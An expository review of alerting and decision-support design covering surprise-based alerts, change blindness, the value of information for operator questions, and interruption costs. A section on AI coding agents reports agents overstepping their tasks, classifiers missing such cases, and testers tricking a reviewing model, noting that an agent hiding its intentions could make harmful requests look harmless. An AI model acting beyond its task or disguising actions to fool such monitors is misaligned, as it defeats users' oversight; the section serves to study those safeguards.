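The model of what commuters expect was deliberately much simpler. It included only how often each bottleneck was jammed in each 15-minute period of the week, adjusted for weather and holidays. Horvitz and colleagues assumed that people who drive the same roads every day learn roughly this much. The service marked a bottleneck with an exclamation point if its current state had a probability of 0.10 or less under this model. Users could also ask to be alerted to surprises on their own route at the times they commuted.

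Suppose a bottleneck is jammed on 94% of Tuesdays at 5:15 p.m. and on 4% of Sundays at 2 p.m. The system doesn't highlight a jam on Tuesday, even a bad one, because the operator expects one. It does highlight a jam on Sunday. It also highlights an open road on Tuesday, which is good news for someone deciding when to leave work.

If a bottleneck is jammed half the time at a certain hour, neither a jam nor a clear road counts as a surprise under this definition. Yet a commuter who can't predict whether the road will be jammed has more to gain from finding out than one who is nearly always right. A surprise flag works best for people with strong expectations that are occasionally wrong, and a service should still show everyone else the ordinary forecast, as JamBayes did.

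Horvitz and colleagues also tried to predict surprises 30 minutes ahead. They collected past surprises, along with everything the system had known half an hour before each one, and trained a model to recognize the warning signs. For example, after an accident at one bottleneck at certain times of day, the model gave a 50% probability that another bottleneck, across Lake Washington, would be surprisingly empty half an hour later. A driver who had seen the accident would probably not expect the other bottleneck to be empty.

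They trained this model on three-quarters of the cases and tested it on the rest, leaving out bottlenecks that were already in a surprising state. At many bottlenecks, it could predict about half of the surprises with a false-alarm rate of about 0.05. If a surprise follows 50 of every 1,000 ordinary moments, the model would predict 25 of them and give about 48 false alerts, so about one alert in three would be correct. That accuracy seems acceptable for planning a drive home, where a false alert does little harm.

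The study's main weakness is that the researchers never checked whether drivers were surprised. The 0.10 limit and the simple model were reasonable guesses about what commuters expect. A newcomer to Seattle would be surprised much more often, and a sports fan who knows the schedule would be surprised less often. Horvitz and colleagues suggested letting users choose a model that matched their knowledge, such as one that included sports events.

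### Change blindness

An operator may have a good idea of what is normal and still miss a change on the screen. A change usually produces a flicker or movement that catches the eye. If people look away or the screen goes blank for a moment, they lose that cue and have to compare the new picture with their memory of the old one. They often miss even large differences, an effect called change blindness. St. John and Smallman explain in *Getting Back Up to Speed* (2006) that people remember only the few details they needed at the time, so they have little to compare with. On a radar screen, the aircraft also move during the interruption, and the operator has to work out which symbol is which.

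People also overestimate how well they notice changes. Smallman and St. John review two experiments on this in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*. In a simplified naval task, participants watched aircraft around a ship and reported significant changes, such as a turn toward the ship. In the first experiment, participants without an aid correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes, and their confidence in their ability fell by 26% after they tried the task.

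Smallman and St. John's remedy is a change-history table beside the map. When the computer detects a significant change, it adds a row with the time, the aircraft and what changed. Clicking on a row highlights that aircraft on the map. In the first experiment, with 40 aircraft on the screen, the table improved the speed of identifying changes by 80% over no aid, and by 40% over a display that circled each changed aircraft in red and had a plain list of changes beside the map. The circles all looked the same and cluttered the map.

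The second experiment tested instant replay, an aid that many people expect to work well. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes divided 35 participants among five displays. Each participant monitored about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios, each with about 36 significant changes. Five times per scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving. Participants with the replay could then watch the missed period at 20 times normal speed.

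People with the basic replay detected about 60% of the changes, the same as people with no aid. A replay that marked each change as it occurred raised detection to nearly 80%, and people with the change-history table detected every change. People with the basic replay took 32 seconds on average to report a change that occurred during an interruption, compared with 23 seconds with no aid and 10 seconds with the table.

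The replay was a disappointment because it showed the missed movements but left the viewer with the hardest part of the task, picking out the few aircraft that mattered from the dozens moving at once. It also took attention away from the live situation, which in effect made the interruption longer. Even so, participants used the basic replay 31 times in the first scenario, 34 in the second and 31 in the third. St. John and colleagues attribute this to a general faith in realistic displays, which seem natural and familiar. Asking these users whether they liked the replay might therefore not have revealed its problems.

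In another version of the display, a red triangle marked each changed aircraft until the participant reported the change. Participants with these markers missed few changes but made more errors than any other group, because the triangle showed which aircraft had changed but not how, and they often had to guess. The message should therefore include the type of change, such as "descended" or "turned toward ship".

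These conditions were nearly ideal for the table, because its list of changes was complete and participants had nothing else to do. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016) describes a harder test, in which 51 students defended a simulated frigate. They had to classify each aircraft by five properties, judge how soon hostile aircraft would arrive, and fire missiles at them. At the same time, they had to notice when an aircraft became hostile. About half the students had a change-history table.

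Here the table did not help students notice critical changes. They missed 14.9% with it and 13.2% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But students with the table more often failed to notice a change even after looking at the changed aircraft or its entry in the table. They also let more hostile aircraft hit the ship and rated their mental load higher (7.2 out of 10, versus 6.3). They spent only about 2% of the time looking at the table, so a display that operators rarely use can still be a burden.

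One likely reason is that the table listed every change, important or not. Each four-minute scenario had 8 critical changes and 25 harmless ones, and each change could take up several lines. Yet the same table helped in a second experiment with 39 other students, whose only task was to report critical changes. They missed fewer changes, responded faster and reported a lower mental load than students without it. So a long list may be tolerable for someone with time to read it, but a busy operator needs the computer to filter and rank the changes first.

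St. John and Smallman suggest that the best display also depends on what the operator is doing. During normal monitoring, a table beside the map distracts less than marks on it. Just after an interruption, when the main task is catching up, it may be better to show recent changes on the map. In a simulated mission, they found that showing new messages on the map immediately and hiding older ones worked better than making users open each message.

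### Leaving out what the operator already knows

Spoken alerts give designers another reason to consider what the operator knows, because a long message delays the next one. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested a voice assistant that shortens or omits alerts about problems the listener probably expects.

The assistant's planner uses a theory of language in which a speaker chooses words by predicting how the listener will interpret them. In a simplified form, it gives each possible message the score

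score = ln(probability that the listener identifies the right problem) − cost of speaking

This example uses an invented penalty of 0.2 per second of speech. In the experiment, full alerts such as "drone 3, battery low" lasted 2.85 seconds on average, and shorter ones such as "battery low" lasted 1.70 seconds. A listener who has been told to expect trouble with drone 3's battery might have a 90% chance of identifying the problem from the short message. The short message then scores −0.45 and the full one −0.57, so the assistant should say "battery low". A listener with no such expectation has to choose among four drones. The short message then scores −1.73, so the assistant should name the drone. The actual planner compares whole sequences of messages, including when to say each one, and updates its estimate of what the listener believes as the situation changes.

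In the study, 114 people each monitored four simulated drones through a grid of 24 numbers, six per drone. During each scene of about 17 seconds, three or four values became critical, and participants had to click on them. Nothing on the screen changed color or flashed. A briefing before each scene covered either 75% or 30% of the upcoming problems. Each participant did 20 scenes, half with each kind of briefing.

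The planner assisted 58 participants. The other 56 had a conventional assistant that described all problems in full, in the order they arose, and could only beep once it had used up its speaking time.

| | Planner | Conventional assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems detected after a 30% briefing | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Problems detected after a 75% briefing | 85.7% | 82.4% |
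| Scenes in which participants rated the assistant helpful | 92.9% | 83.8% |

The overall improvement in detection was statistically significant and did not come from people clicking more indiscriminately. Almost all the benefit was in scenes with little briefing, where participants using the planner also responded about half a second sooner. After a thorough briefing, the differences in detection and speed were not significant. Earlier simulations had predicted the opposite, that people who already knew the most would benefit most.

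People understood the short alerts well. Before the scene ended, participants clicked on a problem that fit the message for 95.3% of short alerts and 97.9% of full ones. With short alerts, their first click was correct 92.7% of the time, although a listener using only the words would have been right 29% of the time. They took 0.62 seconds longer to respond after the end of a short alert than after the end of a full one, but the short alert ended more than a second earlier, so they found the problem about half a second sooner.

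Some of this success may have come from checking the screen, because a person who hears "battery low" can read four battery values. Participants' expectations also mattered. Among the values that fit a message, the odds of a first click were 58% higher for one they had already expected to become critical, even after allowing for the number on the screen. The short alerts worked less well when they were more ambiguous, and if a message could refer to three current problems, participants caught 73% of them.

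The planner's main advantage was probably its choice of which problems to announce. It alerted participants to 94% of the problems that the briefing had left out, while the conventional assistant alerted them to 38%. The planner also announced 83% of the problems that arose latest in a scene. The conventional assistant had run out of speaking time by then and announced none of them. Its users caught 47% of these late problems, compared with 90% for the planner's users.

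Das and colleagues acknowledge that the planner changed the selection, timing and length of alerts together, so they cannot say how much the shortening contributed. Across the 20 scenes, the planner gave only nine more messages than the conventional assistant (49 compared with 40), although an ambiguous message could cover several problems. A fairer comparison would include an assistant that always speaks in full but starts with the problems the listener does not expect. Such an assistant might achieve much of the same benefit without any ambiguity.

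The planner also had an accurate model of what participants knew, because the researchers controlled what participants had been told. A system on a hospital ward would have to guess what a nurse had noticed and remembered, and Das and colleagues did not test what happens when such a guess is wrong. The scenes were short, and the participants were people recruited online, not professional operators.

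Participants did not find the planner more demanding or frustrating, though not all liked it. One said that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down". Participants also did not have a more accurate picture of the whole scene afterward, so an operator who has to brief a colleague at the end of a shift may need a fuller record than the alerts provide.

### How highlighting can fail

Any system that highlights differences can miss a danger that develops slowly. With exponential smoothing, if a signal rises by a steady amount d per reading, the forecast error settles at d/α. If d is 0.1 standard deviations and α is 0.5, the error stays at about 0.2 standard deviations. After 100 readings the signal is 10 standard deviations above where it started, and the system has never come close to alerting. A smaller α would make the error larger, but a slow enough rise would still go unnoticed.

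The simplest protection is to keep a fixed limit alongside the limit on the difference. An engineer can also compare the signal with a baseline from a known normal period, and update that baseline only after somebody has checked the recent data. A real problem can also distort the estimate of normal variation. In Münz and Carle's data, the limits often rose to very high values after an alert because the software counted the anomaly as normal variation. Münz and Carle suggest suspending the updates for a while after each detection.

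A state can also be dangerous without being surprising. Patients in intensive care often have abnormal readings that staff expect, and some of those readings still require treatment. If a nurse knows that a patient has a 40% risk of deteriorating, a system that alerts only to surprises may not issue an alert when the deterioration begins. The decision to alert should therefore depend on the probability and severity of harm, as in the formula for setting thresholds. Surprise is more useful for deciding how prominent an alert should be or how much explanation it needs.

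A system needs a very good model of the operator before it can suppress alerts that it expects to be unsurprising. Suppose repeating something the operator knows does 1 unit of harm, and leaving out something the operator doesn't know does 200. By the same formula, the system should stay silent only if it is at least 99.5% sure that the operator knows. A briefing a minute ago might justify that much confidence, but a briefing at the start of a shift probably would not, since the operator may have forgotten it or handed over to somebody else. Shortening the message is safer than omitting it, because a nurse who hears a vague alert can still look at the screen. An acknowledge button would give the system better evidence, although it would only show that the operator knew about the problem when they pressed it.

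Highlighting some items may cause the operator to neglect the rest. In an invented example, an operator without any aid notices 60% of important changes. With a system that highlights some of these changes, the operator notices all the highlighted ones but only 10% of the rest. If the system highlights 80% of the important changes, the operator notices 82% in total. If it highlights only half, the total falls to 55%, which is worse than no highlighting. The system has to highlight about 56% of the important changes for the operator to notice as many as without it.

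The experiments described here do not show how large this effect is in practice. In the tests by St. John and colleagues, the table listed every significant change, so there were no unlisted ones to neglect. The frigate study comes closest, because its table made people worse at defending the ship, but that table also listed every change. The risk is probably greatest for events the designer did not foresee, since no rule will highlight them and only the operator can notice them. Researchers testing a highlighting system should include some important changes that the system does not mark, and report separately how many of those the operators found.

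## Asking only about uncertainties that could change the decision

An operator gains little from hearing about a surprising observation, or from answering a question, if the best action stays the same. Many decision-support systems ask the operator questions such as "Is this sensor working?" or "May I delete these files?", and each one takes time and attention. According to decision theory, a system should ask only if some possible answer would change the action it recommends, and if the expected gain from that change, called the value of information, outweighs the burden of asking.

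### What a question is worth

Suppose a monitoring system suspects a fault in a pump. Shutting the pump down costs 10 units, with or without a fault. Letting it run costs 100 if there is a fault and nothing if there isn't. The operator can settle the matter by inspecting the pump, and a prompt to do so costs 2. If the probability of a fault is p, the expected costs are

keep running = 100p

shut down = 10

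ask first = 2 + 10p

The last line contains 10p because the operator will shut the pump down only after finding a fault. Without a prompt, the best action changes from running to shutting down when the fault probability, p, reaches 10%. Below 10%, asking is better than running if 2 + 10p is less than 100p, which means p must be above about 2.2%. Above 10%, asking is better than shutting down if 2 + 10p is less than 10, which means p must be below 80%.

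| Fault probability | Best action without asking | Expected cost without asking | Expected cost if the answer were free | Value of information | Gain after paying 2 to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Keep running | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| 5% | Keep running | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | Either | 10 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 50% | Shut down | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | Shut down | 10 | 9 | 1 | −1 |

The question is most valuable at 10%, where the decision flips, even though uncertainty is greatest at 50%. At 50%, half of the inspections only confirm a shutdown that would have happened anyway. At 10%, nine out of ten inspections prevent a needless shutdown.

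A question can be worthless if the operator's answer is unreliable. Suppose the operator judges the pump by its sound and is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is a fault. If the fault probability is 50%, the answer "fault" raises it to 80% and "no fault" lowers it to 20%. Both are above the 10% shutdown threshold, so the system would recommend a shutdown either way, and the answer has no value even though it removes a lot of uncertainty. With this operator, a prompt that costs 2 is worth showing only if the fault probability is between about 5% and 23%.

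The general formula is

value of information = expected cost of the best action now − average expected cost of the best action after each possible answer

A system that evaluates questions one at a time can overlook those that are useful only in combination. Suppose the fault probability is 50% and two independent checks on the pump are available, each 80% accurate and costing 0.5. Neither check alone can change the decision, but two answers of "no fault" would lower the probability to about 6%, and the pump could keep running. Together, the checks reduce the expected cost from 10 to 8.6, a saving of 1.4, and they cost 1 in total.

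### Vista and the Space Shuttle

A system can apply the same test to data it already has, because operators need time to read whatever it displays. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, developed this approach for the flight engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems from NASA's Mission Control. The engineers watched crowded screens of pressures, temperatures and voltages. If something went wrong while an engine was firing, they had to decide quickly whether to stop it. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, while stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean.

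Horvitz and Barry's measure is the expected value of revealed information, or EVRI. If E is the data the engineer can see and e is an additional item that the system could reveal, then

EVRI = expected utility of the action chosen from E and e − expected utility of the action chosen from E alone

The system first works out which action an expert would choose with e and which without it. It then calculates the expected utility of both actions using all the data it has, including items that the engineer has not seen. If the expert would choose the same action either way, the EVRI is zero.

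With the costs from the pump example, suppose the visible readings suggest a 30% chance of a fault, so the operator would shut the pump down. The system has a record of the pressure readings over time which shows that the sensor is failing, and this lowers the probability to 2%. Revealing the record would change the action from a shutdown, which costs 10, to running the pump at an expected cost of 2, so the EVRI is 8. If the record lowered the probability only to 20%, the operator would still shut the pump down and the EVRI would be zero.

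Revealing information can also have negative value. Suppose the visible data suggest a 5% chance of a pump fault, a hidden pressure reading would raise it to 30%, and hidden evidence of a failing sensor would then lower it to 2%. An operator who saw the pressure reading but not the sensor evidence would shut the pump down unnecessarily, so the system should reveal both items or neither.

A second version, the net EVRI, accounts for the time needed to read the extra data, since a correct decision can come too late. A third replaces the ideal expert with a model of what a particular operator would do. Experienced trainers built such models by removing from the expert's model the distinctions that trainees tend to miss. Horvitz and Barry found the expert version more suitable for live monitoring, because only experts made decisions during missions. They thought the third version was promising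 for training.

NASA used only part of this. Vista-II, which went into service in 1993, interpreted live data from the Shuttle. When the probability of a problem exceeded a small threshold, it listed the possible faults by likelihood and the possible actions by expected utility. Only a prototype of the next version, Vista-III, used EVRI to highlight important readings in color. Using EVRI to open additional displays automatically was still under study. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but they give no measurements of whether engineers made better or faster decisions.

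### Forgotten assumptions

EVRI concerns facts that the operator hasn't seen. An operator can also overlook an uncertainty after filling the gap with a guess. In *Display Techniques for Pilot Interactions with Intelligent Avionics*, a report for the US Air Force, Cohen, Tolcott and McIntyre (1987) argue that this happens easily because people reason with mental models, which resemble pictures in that every object has to be somewhere. If a pilot knows only that base A is west of base B and also west of base C, a mental map still has to put B and C in some order. People could keep several maps in mind, but the number grows quickly with each new unknown, so they usually assume one is right and plan to revise it if necessary. They may then lose track of the assumption and feel more certain than they should.

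Cohen and his coauthors proposed displays that match the way pilots picture a situation but include "protective devices" against the errors that result from picturing it that way. In a six-month study, they interviewed three experienced pilots and showed them demonstration displays. The study was too small to establish whether such devices improve decisions.

The value of information can help a system choose which assumptions to ask the operator about. Suppose a pilot assumes that a missile site has a range of 10 miles and plans to pass 15 miles from it. If the only other type of missile the site could have reaches 12 miles, the system doesn't need to ask about the assumption. If the other type reaches 25 miles, the pilot may need a different route, so a reminder could be worth the interruption.

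A display can also show uncertainties without asking about them, but this adds to what the operator has to read. Block (2013), in *Reducing Cognitive Load Using Adaptive Uncertainty Visualization*, tested a display that hid its less relevant elements as the operator's mental load rose. The 24 participants worked faster and more accurately with it than with a standard interface, and their workload was lower. The standard interface did not show the uncertainties, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from hiding elements.

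### Help on request

Designers can avoid many prompts by letting operators ask for help. Ben Yaakov, McCarley and Meyer (2025) studied when people ask in *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty*. Participants classified ambiguous stimuli and could request advice from a decision aid on each trial. The advice was a simple verdict beside the stimulus, a likelihood beside the stimulus, or a likelihood built into the display of the stimulus.

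In a study by Ben Yaakov and colleagues, participants sensibly requested advice more often when the stimulus was hard to judge and when the aid was good. They also requested it more often when it was part of the stimulus display, and this format gave the most accurate decisions. When the advice was shown separately, a likelihood gave more information than a verdict, but participants requested it less often and did worse. The researchers recommend building likelihoods into the main display, and using a simple verdict where that isn't possible.

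Help on request depends on the operator feeling unsure enough to ask. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the best decision changes at a probability of 50%, so operators who ask when they are most uncertain ask at the right time. If one error is much worse than the other, they may not ask when they should. In the pump example, an operator who thinks there is an 8% chance of a fault may feel confident enough not to check, although the answer would be worth 7.2. For rare but serious faults, the system should therefore prompt the operator without waiting to be asked.

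Users may object to this. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use AI agents daily. These agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as building a website. The interviewees wanted help they could start themselves and easily ignore, rather than pop-ups. The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that lists decisions the agent has made without asking. In a test with 16 people, Sidecar helped participants notice gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. But participants also reported a higher workload, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to the task.

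### A budget for questions

A designer who cannot estimate how much each question burdens the operator can limit the number of questions instead. *Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports a health-monitoring pilot that tried this with one participant, a 34-year-old woman with frequent migraines. For 60 days she wore a fitness tracker and rated her stress each evening. A deliberately crude rule flagged a possible migraine whenever her heart-rate variability was unusually low, her sleep was poor or her stress was high. It flagged all 18 migraines but also gave 29 false alarms.

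Hermes questioned her about each signal before deciding whether to alert her. It could ask up to five questions per signal and start one round a day. After each answer, it updated the probability of a migraine with Bayes' rule. It alerted her if the probability rose above 70%, and dismissed the signal without an alert if the probability fell below 20% or the questions ran out.

One morning the probability started at 45%. She reported no visual disturbances, which lowered it to 29%. An hour and a half later, she said light was bothering her, which raised it to 57%. She then reported a mild throbbing in her left temple, which raised it to 84%. The alert came about 1.7 hours before the migraine began. An alert at the first signal would have come 4.5 hours before it began.

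| | Migraines caught (of 18) | False alarms | Questions per signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 18 | 29 | 0 |
| Stricter rule | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Fixed questionnaire | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Hermes | 16 | 2 | 3.2 |

The results are encouraging, but they come from one person, and some of the published figures disagree. For example, the results table lists 16 alerts, but 16 correct alerts and 2 false ones make 18. Questions about head pain partly test whether the migraine has already started, so some of Hermes's accuracy may come from waiting. Two rounds of questions missed a migraine. The participant fell asleep during one, and in the other, five hours before the attack, she truthfully answered no to all five questions.

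Hermes asks the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most, rather than the one expected to improve the decision the most. This probably did little harm here. Chakraborty assigns penalties of 5 to a false alarm, 3 to a missed migraine and 0.5 to a question, so a warning is justified when the probability of a migraine exceeds 62.5%. That threshold is not far from 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. If a miss were 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be about 0.5%, and the two methods could choose very different questions.

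The action a system takes when its budget runs out also matters. With these costs, Hermes should alert her at a probability of 65%, but it stays silent. Chakraborty considers silence acceptable for migraines and suggests referring unresolved heart problems to a clinician.

### AI agents that ask for permission

AI coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write software and run commands on the user's computer. A wrong command can delete data or publish a password, so both were designed to ask the user's permission for many actions. Users nearly always said yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

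Permission prompts can be useful even if users approve almost all of them, because a rare refusal could prevent a disaster. But users have to refuse the right commands. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

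Asking too often makes each answer less informative, which can make a prompt do more harm than good. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would do 1,000 units of harm, and that the interruption from each prompt does 0.3 units of harm. If users catch 89% of dangerous commands, each prompt prevents an average of 0.89 units of harm, so asking is worthwhile. If they catch only 13.6%, each prompt prevents an average of 0.14 units, which is less than the harm from the interruption.

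Users also find ways around the prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) reported that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had let Codex run every command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything.

Both companies now offer a mode in which a second AI model answers most permission requests. In Claude Code, the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without review. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands, and blocks those that look dangerous or exceed what the user asked for. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026.

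The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. In an earlier and harder test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic concedes that the classifier may be worse than careful human review. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, most of them presumably harmless.

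OpenAI's version similarly uses a model to review actions that would otherwise interrupt the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from its internal use, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area of the computer and needed no approval. Of the other 720, the reviewing model approved 713 and rejected seven. After those rejections, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer caught 90.3% of cases in which the agent overstepped its task. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have tricked the reviewer into approving commands, and that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

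Neither product calculates the value of each question, but both order their checks by the same logic. They run the check that uses fewer resources first and ask a person only in the few cases where an answer is likely to matter.

### AI agents that ask for clarification

Agents also ask what the user wants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Asking more on harder tasks seems reasonable, though Anthropic notes that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

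*PersonaCUABench*, which tests agents that operate a computer for users with different habits, suggests that many of the questions agents ask are poor ones. Of the 609 questions agents asked in this October 2026 benchmark, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. The agents also missed many chances to ask. On tasks that involved finding information, where users left out the most, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases.

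*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents weigh the expected gain from each question against the effort it demands of the user. It criticizes a common approach, in which the agent asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, because the right level differs from task to task. In the pump example, a system with a 90% confidence rule does not ask when the fault probability is 9%, because it is 91% confident that the pump is fine, even though asking would bring a net gain of about 6.

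*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a benchmark based on the value of information. An agent has to make a plan, but only the person it is helping knows some of the relevant facts. For each fact, a solver (a program that finds the best plan) calculates how much worse the plan could turn out if the agent doesn't learn it. The benchmark also includes facts that make no difference to the plan, so it can separate useful questions from unnecessary ones without relying on anyone's opinion.

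Whether a question is worth asking also depends on who else is asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyzes the case where one person supervises several agents at once, so answering one delays the others. If that delay raised the cost of asking about the pump from 2 to 6, the prompt would be worthwhile only if the probability of a fault were between about 7% and 40%. The paper also shows that an agent may ask sooner if it has more work it can do without the answer, presumably because it can keep working while it waits. Asking sooner increases the demand on the supervisor.

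### Systems that are confidently wrong

The test has one serious weakness, which is that the system uses its own probabilities to decide whether to ask. Suppose it puts the chance of a pump fault at 1% when the true figure is 10%. It calculates that an answer is worth 0.9, less than the asking cost of 2, so it lets the pump run without asking. The true expected cost of doing so is 10, compared with 3 if it had asked. The calculation is correct, but the system needs the answer because its estimate is wrong. If a fault is missing from the model, the system treats its probability as zero and never asks about it.

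AI agents often fail in this way. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removed information that agents needed for a task but let them ask a person for it. Leading models completed 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. A smaller model trained with rewards for asking about the missing information, but not for asking indiscriminately, got better at both asking and completing the tasks. These results date from April 2026, and newer models may do better, but the low rate of questions in *PersonaCUABench* suggests that the problem persists.

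Better calibration is the most direct remedy. A second reviewer can also help if it doesn't share the first system's mistakes. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. For irreversible actions, a fixed rule is safer than any estimate. Claude Code's automatic mode is designed never to approve sending private data to outsiders, however harmless the action seems, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

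A designer can also have the system ask a few questions at random in cases where the test would keep it silent. Suppose the operator inspects 50 pumps to which the system has assigned a 1% chance of a fault. If that estimate is right, the chance of finding three or more faults is only about 1%. If the true rate is 10%, the chance is 89%. The inspections cost 100 units in total, and each avoided mistake of this kind saves an average of 7, so the savings exceed the cost if the inspections improve the system's decisions on 15 later pumps. However, the requests must be spread out and indistinguishable from ordinary prompts, or the operator may answer as carelessly as someone who has already clicked "yes" 50 times.

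## Choosing the moment to interrupt

In the pump example, every prompt did the same harm, but the real harm depends on what the operator is doing when the prompt appears. Interrupting a nurse who is measuring out a drug is riskier than interrupting one who is walking back to the desk. A system can therefore do less harm by delaying some alerts, but the problem may get worse before the operator hears about it.

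### What an interruption costs

One measure of disruption is the time an operator needs to resume a task after an interruption. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton had 96 students plan missions for simulated tanks, which required tracking fuel, ammunition and distances. Thirty times per session, the computer switched them to a radar task for 30 to 45 seconds. When they returned, the students took 3.8 seconds on average to make their first action, compared with 1.9 seconds between ordinary actions.

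Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain the delay with a model of memory in which the intention to take the next step competes with other intentions and fades when it is not in use. In a simplified form, its strength is

activation = ln(n / √T)

where n is the number of times the person has called the intention to mind and T is the number of seconds since it was formed. Someone who concentrates on the next step for 1.5 seconds might call it to mind 15 times, for an activation of 2.5. After a 6-second interruption the activation is 1.7, after 30 seconds it is 1.0, and after a minute 0.6. Most of the loss occurs early, so shortening an interruption from three minutes to one should help much less than shortening it from 30 seconds to 5.

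Experiments with interruptions of up to a minute support the model. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found that people took longer to resume a task after longer interruptions and after more demanding ones, which leave less opportunity to rehearse the next step. Earlier studies had often found no effect of duration, and some had found that people worked faster when interrupted, perhaps because they made up the lost time elsewhere.

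In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), people had to keep their place in a sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they did the wrong step next, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other kinds of error did not increase. An alert that takes only a moment to dismiss can therefore cause mistakes if it arrives in the middle of a checklist.

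The best-known evidence from safety-critical work comes from two teaching hospitals in Sydney. Westbrook and colleagues (2010), in *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, observed 98 nurses preparing and giving 4,271 medications. Each interruption was associated with 12.7% more clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, and 12.1% more procedural failures, such as poor aseptic technique. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four. Experienced nurses were as likely to make clinical errors as less experienced ones.

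The raw counts show a less regular pattern:

| Interruptions | Administrations | With a procedural failure | With a clinical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,005 | 69.6% | 25.3% |
| One or more | 2,266 | 78.6% | 24.7% |
| Exactly three | 175 | 84.6% | 38.9% |

Interrupted administrations as a whole had no more clinical errors than uninterrupted ones. (The middle row is the totals minus the uninterrupted cases.) The 12.7% figure comes from a statistical model and probably depends heavily on the few administrations with several interruptions.

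Observational data also cannot show that the interruptions caused the errors. A complicated drug takes longer to prepare, which leaves more time for both interruptions and mistakes. A colleague may also interrupt because something has already gone wrong. The study counted interruptions in general, so it doesn't measure the harm done by alerts specifically.

Experiments can avoid the first two problems. In a simulated chemotherapy clinic, *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* found that significantly more nurses made errors when they were interrupted. Of 18 interrupted nurses, 17 made an error checking the volume programmed into a pump. After the researchers introduced measures to protect the task, 11 of 19 did. This is good evidence that interruptions cause errors, but the error rates are too high to tell us much about the size of the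 effect on a real ward.

A randomized trial on real wards could measure that effect, but only if it reduced interruptions. The trial reported in *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors* did not clearly do so. Interruptions affected 15.0% of observed administrations in the group with vests and 20.8% in the group without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group with vests also had fewer interruptions before the trial began (13.4% compared with 23.8%).

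### Weighing interruption against delay

Horvitz and two colleagues at Microsoft Research turned this trade-off into a rule for email alerts in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999). The system doesn't know exactly what the operator is doing, so it averages the cost of interrupting over the possibilities:

expected interruption cost = sum, over all states of attention, of P(state) × cost of interrupting in that state

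Operators also look at their messages without an alert, so an alert is useful only because it informs them sooner:

expected loss from waiting = expected loss per minute × expected minutes until the operator would look anyway

The system should alert when the expected loss from waiting is greater than the expected interruption cost.

Suppose a message loses 0.5 units of value per minute and the operator would check it in 10 minutes without being interrupted. Waiting loses 5 units. The loss from interrupting is 8 units if the operator is focused, which has a probability of 0.7, and 1 unit if not. The expected loss from interrupting is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 units, which is more than 5, so the system waits.

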